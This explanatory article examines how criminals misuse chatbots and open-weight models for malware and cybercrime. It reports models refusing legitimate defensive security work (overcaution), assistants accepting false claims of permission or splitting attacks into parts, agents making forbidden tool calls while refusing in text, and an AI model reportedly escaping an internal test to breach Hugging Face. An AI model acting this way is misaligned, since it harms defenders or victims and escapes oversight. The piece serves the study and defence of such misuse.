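# Misuse of chatbots for malicious code and cybercrime, and the added risk from open-weight models

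## What counts as misuse of a chatbot, and what makes a model open-weight?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language and can write working computer code. Most people who ask for code want it for honest work, but some want to break into computers, steal data or cheat people. A chatbot that helps them may save them time or supply a skill they lack. Developers train their chatbots to decline such requests and watch for users who keep making them. Some developers also publish the model behind a chatbot, so anyone can download it, change how it behaves and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

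### One request from two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short script that lists every user account on a company's network. An administrator needs that list to close the accounts of staff who have left, but an intruder who already controls one of the company's machines could use it to choose whose password to steal next. According to MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, knowing which accounts exist helps intruders guess passwords, send deceptive emails to chosen people and take accounts over. Commands that come with the operating system are often enough to produce the list. The entry also records two intrusions in which the attackers used Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, to find accounts.

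An administrator and an intruder could use the same script, but criminal law distinguishes them by whether they have permission. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally enters a computer system "without right". It also requires them to criminalise making, selling or possessing a program designed mainly for such offences if the person intends that use, but it imposes no liability when the program is for "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The newer *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the text that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, has nearly the same wording on both points. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, and it needs 40 states to become parties before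 it takes effect.

In both treaties, cybercrime covers more than hacking. It includes offences against computers and data, such as breaking in, intercepting messages or deleting files, and older crimes that people commit by computer, such as forgery and fraud. Under the UN treaty, fraud includes any deception through a computer system that tricks a person out of money or property. That would cover a scam email drafted by a chatbot, even if no computer was harmed.

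Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without permission. NIST, the American standards agency, defines it more formally as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The account script is not malware by this definition, although several of the malicious programs in MITRE's entry contain a function that does the same job. The script is also not an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Security staff write exploits too, often to prove that a flaw is real before asking someone to fix it.

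A dual-use request is one that both a defender and an attacker could have good reason to make. The account script is a mild example, and some requests are much more likely to come from one than the other. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorts the riskier ones into two groups. "Prohibited use" covers writing ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and copying out data in bulk, because almost nobody does these for defence. "High risk dual use" covers exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools, which the company blocks by default but may unblock for a defender who applies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) leaves some harmless security work open to every user, including reviewing code for weaknesses and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code.

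The kind of request doesn't always show whether it is misuse. A person's right to enter a network depends on a job or a contract, and neither is visible in the text of a request. An intruder can type that he is the administrator. To tell an intruder from an administrator, a developer has to look at what else the user asks for or find out who the user is.

### How developers make a chatbot, and where they put the protections

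The core of a chatbot is a model, a very large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called weights, which determine what the model does with any input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at these weights.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text and other material, much of it from the internet. Some remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge at this stage. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly each time it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and programming but has not been specifically trained to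 answer people's requests or refuse them.

Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developer's scoring system rewards some and penalises others, often based on what human raters prefer. The same methods teach refusal when the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals and the scoring rewards refusing. Refusal training therefore comes late, after the model has learned to program. A developer could hardly remove all the knowledge an intruder might use, since the account script draws on the same knowledge as other network administration.

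People use the finished model as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts, some of which are there for safety. A developer can therefore put protections in the model, around the model and at the account level.

The protection within the model comes from refusal training. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes the safeguards on the company's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives help with stealing credentials as an example of what the model is trained to refuse.

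Developers put system-level safeguards around the model, mainly classifiers, which are programs that sort text or activity into harmful and harmless. A classifier can check the request, the answer or both, and the developer can replace it without retraining the model. When OpenAI's classifiers detect signs of suspicious cyber activity, they can send the user's traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, instead of ending the conversation. The company acknowledges that this will sometimes happen to people doing legitimate work, or work unrelated to security.

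Account-level protections apply to the person using the chatbot. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn a user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. Companies can also loosen restrictions for users whose identity they have checked, which is called trusted access. OpenAI asks users who want the full model for risky security work to verify who they are. Anthropic's programme had three tiers by October 2026, and individuals could apply only for the one called Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government together review each organisation for the most permissive tier. Members must generally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it may later narrow or withdraw their access.

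The account is the only one of the three places where a developer can learn something about permission. The developer knows a verified security firm's name and stated line of work, but still cannot see whether a network's owner has agreed to a particular test.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model, such as GPT-5 or any of the Claude models, is available only through a service its developer controls, either a chat window or a programming interface that lets other software send requests. The weights stay on machines the developer runs or supervises. All three kinds of protection apply, and the developer can restrict or withdraw the model after release.

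An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples include the DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and Moonshot Kimi families. Many people use these models through a website, where the company running the site can add classifiers and close accounts, as with a closed model. People who run the weights on their own or rented hardware use the model without such a company in between. Of the developer's three protections, only refusal training is included in the download, and it exists only in the values of the weights, which the user can change.

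People often loosely call open-weight models "open-source". Open-source software is software whose source code, the human-readable text of the program, anyone may study, change and share for any purpose. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. Studying how a model was made, or rebuilding it, requires the training data and the code that cleaned the data and ran the training, and developers who publish weights often keep these private. Some also attach licences that forbid certain uses, which an open-source licence does not do. The distinction matters less for misuse, because someone who wants to run a model unobserved needs only the weights and some ordinary software to run them.

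### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot that only converses can write the account script, but a person has to run it, read the output, fix any errors and decide what to do next. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps itself, such as running commands or opening files. This requires additional software, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, that lets the model plan ahead and act on what it finds. An agent given the same task can run the script, pick out the accounts with the widest powers and go on to the next step.

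Both intrusions in MITRE's entry involved an agent of this kind. Using an agent instead of a conversation affects how much skill the human needs, since running and repairing code used to be a fair part of the work. It also changes what a developer has to watch, from a request and an answer to a long run of commands, most of which would look routine on their own.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a company takes many steps, and a chatbot that helps with one may not help with another. For example, a chatbot that writes a convincing email in fluent Danish may get an attacker into the company's network but leave him unable to go further. Evidence about AI and hacking is much easier to weigh when we know which stage it concerns.

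The standard catalogue of what intruders do is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks. MITRE (2026) describes it as providing "a common language" for defenders. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is the intruder's reason for an action, and a technique is a way of carrying it out. For example, listing accounts is a technique under the tactic Discovery, in which the intruder is trying to understand the surroundings. The part on company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Reports from before April 2026 list 14 tactics because that month's release split Defense Evasion in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

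Most discussions don't need all fifteen tactics that MITRE lists. Six simpler stages cover most of them, and the table matches each stage to the corresponding tactics.

| Stage | What the intruder does | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information for planning the attack | Reconnaissance |
| Building tools | Writes or obtains malware and exploits, sets up servers and accounts | Resource Development |
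| Getting in | Enters the network, runs malicious code, keeps a foothold | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence |
| Moving between machines | Explores the network, steals passwords, gains higher permissions, spreads | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| Taking data | Collects files of interest and copies them out | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Extortion | Locks or destroys data, or threatens to publish it, and demands payment | Impact, in part |

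Stealth, Defense Impairment (breaking the tools that defenders rely on) and Command and Control (communicating with the captured machines) have no rows of their own because they go on through most of an intrusion. Extortion fits poorly under Impact, which MITRE defines as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data, because a gang that copies files and threatens to publish them may not damage anything. Impact also covers saboteurs who wreck a network without asking for money.

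The rows are in a typical order, but attackers skip, repeat and reorder stages depending on the target and their own skills. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* gives this as the reason ATT&CK has no fixed order.

### From 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Within months, police agencies and security companies were warning that criminals could use it to draft scam messages and simple malware. During 2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising their own chatbots, which would supposedly refuse no request. In February 2024, *Hacking with AI*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, still treated how much chatbots helped attackers as an open question, and analyzed it by phase of attack and type of attacker.

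Coding agents made the question more pressing in 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* named the company's own agents, including Claude Code, as a new source of risk and added a section to its rules that prohibits breaking into computers and networks. The models behind such agents were also improving fast. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag test, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden markers. GPT-5 scored 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. Models could already build some working exploits before 2026, but they became considerably better at it that year, and the companies changed how they released them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which its safety rules require extra safeguards.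 Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. By October MITRE had added AI-enabled techniques to its catalogue, along with a campaign in which intruders used AI to breach Mexican government systems.

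## Why does a chatbot trained to refuse still write malicious code?

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples in its training. It works best when the user admits to a criminal purpose, and much less well when the request looks like ordinary technical work, as a lot of the work in a cyberattack does.

### The model cannot check permission

An intruder can ask for the account script in the same words as an administrator and claim the same permission. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the security company Cisco Talos read prompt logs from real attackers' machines and found that most of these attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model then complied.

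A developer could train the model to distrust such claims, but honest users make them too. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, taken from an American competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from refused requests and retried them, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past refusal training.

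Claiming to have permission helped the attackers Talos described but hurt these students. The models and settings differed, but in both cases the result did not depend on whether the claim was true.

### Harmful work can consist of harmless-looking parts

A user can also ask for an attack one piece at a time. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) calls this request segmentation. Each request contributes so little to the attack that refusing it would seem absurd, and a model that judges requests one by one never reaches one it should refuse.

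Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built simulated agent runs from harmful goals that other researchers had split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. In one run, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Nothing marks message 14 as the start of a theft, and by message 69 the attacker already has the data. The researchers tried 17 configurations of a separate monitoring program that reads the run. The better configurations distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones well, but all 17 did poorly at raising the alarm after the first harmful step and before the crime was complete.

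It is less clear how much splitting a task helps an attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports only modest gains on cyber questions, smaller than those on biology questions. The attacker has to divide the task sensibly and combine the answers, which is probably harder for a beginner than for a professional. However, the test used questions and answers, whereas an agent can do some of the combining itself.

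### Refusal training does not reach every situation

Even with perfect feedback during training, a model may not behave correctly in situations the training did not cover, according to Bengio and colleagues. For example, some researchers found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were rare in their training data. Developers respond with adversarial training, constructing attacks on the model and training it to resist them. They need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they usually lag behind attackers. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

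The move from chatbots to agents created a larger gap of this kind. Refusal training mostly teaches a model what to write, but an agent also acts by calling tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models harmful requests in fields such as medicine, finance and computer infrastructure. Sometimes a model made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its written answer. This happened 219 times even under instructions to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

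*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models that had refused harmful requests in chat would also refuse matching requests when they had tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the matching requests led to an unsafe tool call. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, so the rates may differ for malicious code.

To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests. The average difference serves as a rough signal of refusal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Strengthening it further nearly eliminated unsafe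 calls, but also stopped the models from using tools for harmless requests or spoiled their answers.

Long tasks also make refusal less likely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that harmful intent in the original request becomes less prominent as the results of tool calls pile up. Repeating the request just before the final answer partly restored the refusals. This only helps if the request shows harmful intent, and a user who wants an exploit can supply the flawed program and ask for one without revealing a harmful purpose.

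### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it did not

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested both sorts of request on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers. It left the model's refusal training intact and added no filters, which would be the usual setup for someone who downloads the model.

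The first test had 30 single requests for help with activities such as developing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. Because so much security work is dual-use, CAISI wrote each request with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the jailbreak that worked best on it out of 30 publicly known ones they tried. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

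In the second test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Each task supplies a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes the flaw. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could, and it never refused.

CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request lacks "overtly malicious framing". That is a reasonable reading, but the tests differed in more than the stated purpose. One used single questions, while the other used long tasks with tools, where models refuse less reliably anyway. It is also debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused the second set, since security researchers routinely build exploits for known flaws. A cleaner test would give a model the same task with and without a stated purpose. Linder and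 colleagues report a pair of requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked the model to collect files likely to hold passwords and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other.

The samples are also small. A model that refused a quarter of such exploit tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), assuming the tasks were independent. These ten all concerned the same piece of software, so they are weaker evidence than ten unrelated tasks would be. The result makes it unlikely that GLM-5.2 often refuses this kind of work, but we can't infer from it whether the model refuses occasionally or how it would respond to, say, a request for ransomware with no stated purpose.

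### Refusing too much and too little

Suppose 990 defenders and ten criminals ask a chatbot for a working exploit for the same known flaw. If their requests read alike, the model can only help all of them or none. A stricter model helps fewer criminals but also refuses more defenders.

Every field has requests that could be either harmful or legitimate, but in most fields the harmful ones are easier to recognise than in security. People seldom have a good reason to want instructions for a petrol bomb, whereas security defenders need the attack itself. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, makes this point in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI refusals. He argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The supposed flaw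 may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. After the repair, the researcher runs the attack again to see whether the fix works.

Linder and colleagues point out that the benefit to defence adds up over many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm. A developer therefore has to weigh frequent small losses from refusing legitimate requests against rare large losses from helping attackers, with little data on either.

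There is good evidence that models refuse requests from defenders. In the student competition, Campbell and colleagues counted both outright refusals and vague answers as refusals. By that count, models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. The models tested are old, but newer ones have also refused defenders.

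In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked this because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the logs from leaving the company. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI had been running it without safety filters. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before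 an incident.

Smaller cases are probably more common, although nobody seems to have counted them. A product engineer describes one in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code found a security problem in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. InternetUA reports that even researchers whose identity a company has verified may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. It also reports that some teams have moved this work to open-weight models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security departments to track how often their models refuse.

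Refusing too little can also hurt a developer. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, partly because of a report that users could get past their safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Dozens of security leaders objected that the move might weaken American defences. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying that the move set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

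### Would better training solve the problem?

Better training can reduce some of these failures. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small trial that trained models to refuse in text, using examples without tool calls, and then checked whether they still called tools for harmful requests. The rate of these calls fell by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in another and 61.5 in a third, and all three still handled the test's harmless requests properly. Runs with other models were inconclusive, and each result comes from a single training run, so developers could not rely on the method yet. But the results suggest that the gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on training.

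Developers could also train models to ignore a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content, as Linder and colleagues propose. Their criteria are how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for such a thing. This approach would treat their two password-collecting requests alike. As they acknowledge, it would miss an attack split into small parts, because it rates one request at a time.

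Training cannot supply a fact that is missing from the request, such as whether the user has permission. One reply is that administrators and intruders rarely send identical text over a whole conversation, so a more capable model could use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and an agent could inspect the target. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, recommend that agents find out what kind of system they are dealing with before deciding whether to refuse.

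Researchers had eight models plan security assessments of real websites in government, healthcare, power and transport. When asked afterwards whether the site looked real, the models said yes in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, yet six of the eight had never refused. The task did not include an actual attack, which may partly excuse the lack of refusals. In another test, the models could attack flawed pages that the researchers had inserted into real sites. A model inspected the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Some of the same models had refused every time when a harmless practice server had a real organisation's web address.

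These models could often judge the context but did not act on that judgement. This partly supports the reply, because developers can train a model to act on what it finds. In the test with inserted pages, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, while three of the others, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused, so developers' choices matter. Newer models may do better. But recognising a real hospital's website doesn't show whether the user has permission to test it, since hospitals hire people to do that and an intruder can forge a contract. Evidence of permission has to come from outside the conversation, for example through trusted access.

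## What do criminals ask chatbots for, and which models do they use?

Companies that host chatbots can read banned users' requests, security researchers sometimes recover attackers' own records, and academics can read what people on criminal forums write about their tools. In all three sources, many of the requests are for help with code. Very little of this evidence covers people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so we know much more about what criminals ask closed models than about how many have stopped using them.

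### What 832 banned accounts asked Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found these accounts, and the study includes 832 that had enough detail to match against MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic summarised what each account did, picked out the techniques in the summary and looked them up in the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

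Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67.3%). Hiding malicious files or code from defenders appeared in 64.7%, collecting data from a captured machine in 55.9%, and disabling defences in 54.9%. An attacker can write the code for all of these before entering anyone's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to spread between machines, known as lateral movement. Lateral movement, gaining higher permissions, copying data out and damaging systems together made up 8.7% of the observations.

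The later stages may make up a small share for several reasons. Intruders have had good tools for moving through networks for years and may not need a chatbot. Many intrusions also fail before they get that far. Anthropic also closes the accounts of people it catches, so someone caught while still writing malware never reaches the later stages, at least on that account. If this happens often, the study understates how many of these people would have used Claude inside a network.

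About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. People also use Claude Code to write and repair programs, so the share that ran autonomous attacks may be lower. Accounts that used only the chat window had about the same risk scores as those that used only Claude Code.

### How Anthropic scored the risk

Each account received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The usual formula in computer security instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. This suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing.

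Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserved a defender's attention, and they give an example where multiplying would mislead. An inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose the three parts of the score are 0, 30 and 30 (I made up these numbers; they aren't Anthropic's). Multiplying them gives 0, while adding them gives 60. When the parts are added, though, a high score doesn't mean an attack took place or would have worked.

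The average risk score was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). For example, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. That group had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the campaign itself.

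### Did the accounts become more dangerous?

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that users were moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Detection could produce such a rise in two ways. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, more of them would appear among the banned accounts even if their number among all users stayed the same. Anthropic also included only accounts with detailed records, and a more detailed record can reveal risky activity that a thin one would miss. The second effect was probably not very large, because the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year.

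The requests changed less than the risk labels. Account discovery, the technique behind the account script, rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of data out of a network rose by 6.2%. Developing capabilities, the family that includes malware, fell by 12%, and phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages, fell by 8.6%. These changes point towards work inside networks, as Anthropic argues, but they are small compared with the rise of 22.6 percentage points in the share of riskier accounts. Many accounts may have scored close to the line between low and medium risk, so that a small general increase carried many of them across it. Claude also improved during the year, which could have raised the part of the score for the model's contribution even if users asked for the same things.

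Anthropic chose the accounts, wrote the summaries, and designed and applied the score, and outsiders can't see the conversations. The company has an interest in showing that it catches attackers, and perhaps that its models are powerful. I see no sign that it distorted the counts, and a company that wanted to look harmless would be unlikely to publish them. The count of malware accounts deserves more trust than the rise in risk, because deciding whether someone asked for malware takes much less judgement than deciding how many points the request is worth.

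Neither figure is an estimate for criminals in general, because the study leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't notice, attackers it noticed but knew little about, and everyone who used another company's model.

### What attackers left on their own machines

The prompt logs that Cisco Talos studied avoid the first of these gaps. Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store records of users' requests on the user's machine, and attackers had accidentally exposed theirs online, so the collection may include people whom no AI company had caught. In August 2026 Talos sorted what it found into three kinds of use.

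Some attackers used a model to write software. One wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic from captured devices, and seemed already to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another collected published research on a known software flaw and used the assistant to turn it into a system for stealing passwords and keys from vulnerable servers. Others used AI to expand a criminal business. For example, a Russian-speaking fraudster was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. A third group looked for vulnerabilities, either to earn bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of flaws) or for purposes Talos could not establish. At least one of these users seemed to be an honest researcher with a list of permitted targets, so not all of the logs are evidence of crime.

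Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Attackers claimed to have permission or described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, and the model often went ahead. In one case, an assistant objected that a bulk-email project was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that the addresses belonged to his own former users. The assistant accepted this without evidence and offered an innocent explanation for file names suggesting the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

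Models sometimes resisted these requests. Several demanded proof of permission before testing a company's systems, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. The assistant helping the man with the televisions also began to object once his real purpose became clear, but it had already written the basic tool.

Talos describes its collection as "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many attackers are in it, so we can't compare its finding that "most" of them got past the safeguards with the success rate in a laboratory test. Attackers who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than average, although some of them were quite capable.

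### How much the user's skill mattered

Skilled users got much better results from the same kinds of tools, according to Talos. The most capable group built a framework of more than a dozen specialised agents that could handle everything from studying a target to maintaining access to its network without human involvement. Talos found that the group had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

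The bulk-email operator falls in between. He knew a lot about sending email and little about programming, and he left nearly all the programming to the assistant. It built him a working platform for tens of millions of addresses. But the digital signatures that help mail providers recognise genuine senders failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting his messages. He noticed several implausible statistics and told the assistant to investigate. In much of the record, the assistant is repairing faults it had introduced earlier. The assistant clearly extended what he could do, but he needed his own knowledge of email to see when something was wrong.

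A less experienced security worker had an AI assistant write and run a program that tried around 1.9 million passwords against websites, but none was correct.

Both this finding and Anthropic's can be right, though they seem to conflict. In Anthropic's study, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. That score rises with the model's contribution, which may well be largest for someone who can't program. Talos looked at what the finished project could do, and a beginner can get a great deal of help and still end up with a poor tool.

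### Mostly familiar work, done faster

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers accounts the company banned. Attackers added ChatGPT to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. One Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so he asked for components that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. A group of Chinese-speaking users used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and fix their own tools. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of these attackers a new offensive capability.

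OpenAI reports that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, while Talos calls the safeguards ineffective. Both can be true, because attackers can get what they want without making such requests.

The finding about new capabilities is more dated. It concerns models from before the large improvements of 2026, and OpenAI could not see what attackers did with the code after they left its platform. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has case studies of scams and covert influence campaigns but none of malware development, though that may only reflect which cases the company chose to publish. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that report, again describes people combining AI with older tools, and adds that they may use different models at different points in their work.

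Posts on criminal forums show a similar pattern, and no company selected the people who wrote them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched forum discussions for AI-related terms and collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the collection to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

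Forum members mostly used chatbots for generic programming, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies, instead of searching for error messages or copying code from websites. Beginners who wanted to commit crimes usually did better with ready-made scripts than with chatbots. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or substantially improve malware. The most common criminal uses were producing large numbers of low-value web pages, running social media bots and some kinds of fraud. From January 2026, many more members took up Claude for programming, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

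The forums in this study are open to anyone, so it provides little evidence about invitation-only groups or state hackers. The researchers respond that a really useful method would normally lead to guides, tools and services for sale on the open forums, and they found hardly any. That argument is good for ordinary cybercrime but weaker for a small group that makes more money by keeping its method secret.

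### What sellers of criminal chatbots actually provide

WormGPT and FraudGPT made the market for criminal chatbots famous in 2023, and journalists and security companies often repeated the sellers' descriptions of them. The sellers could not have come close to affording to train a large model from scratch, so each product had to run on a model that someone else had trained.

Some sellers pass their customers' requests to a closed model with a jailbreak attached. *Malla* (2024), an early study of such services, examined one service's traffic and found requests sent to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a label for a jailbreak. According to Hughes and colleagues, the 212 services in that study relied on only eight underlying services. In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown found that a subscription chatbot advertised as unrestricted was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, according to Todd in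 *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Such sellers depend on the company behind the model, which can fix the weakness or close the account.

An open-weight model removes that dependence. *Malla* describes another early service that used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. Hughes and colleagues quote a farewell message from people who claimed to have built one of the best-known criminal chatbots, but don't name the product. The self-described builders wrote that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, and admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

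Luciferus, which appeared in August 2026, probably belongs to this group too. Its seller claims that it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (weights). *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, which a mainstream chatbot should refuse to write. Luciferus supplied source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so we don't know whether it works.

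Other buyers got much less than they paid for. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one "hacker AI", according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The product used an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. It drew its answers from public articles about security. It lacked the advertised ability to scan networks and generate viruses that keep changing their form. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid.

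Advertisements are therefore poor evidence of what a product can do. This includes recent ones for MessiahGPT, which its sellers promote for ransomware and phishing (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for free access to such chatbots, but no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully. Discussion of them has declined since early 2024. Many forum members instead trade accounts on ordinary chatbots, and in 2026 the researchers saw more sellers falsely claiming to have access to Claude to sell.

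### Are criminals moving to open-weight models?

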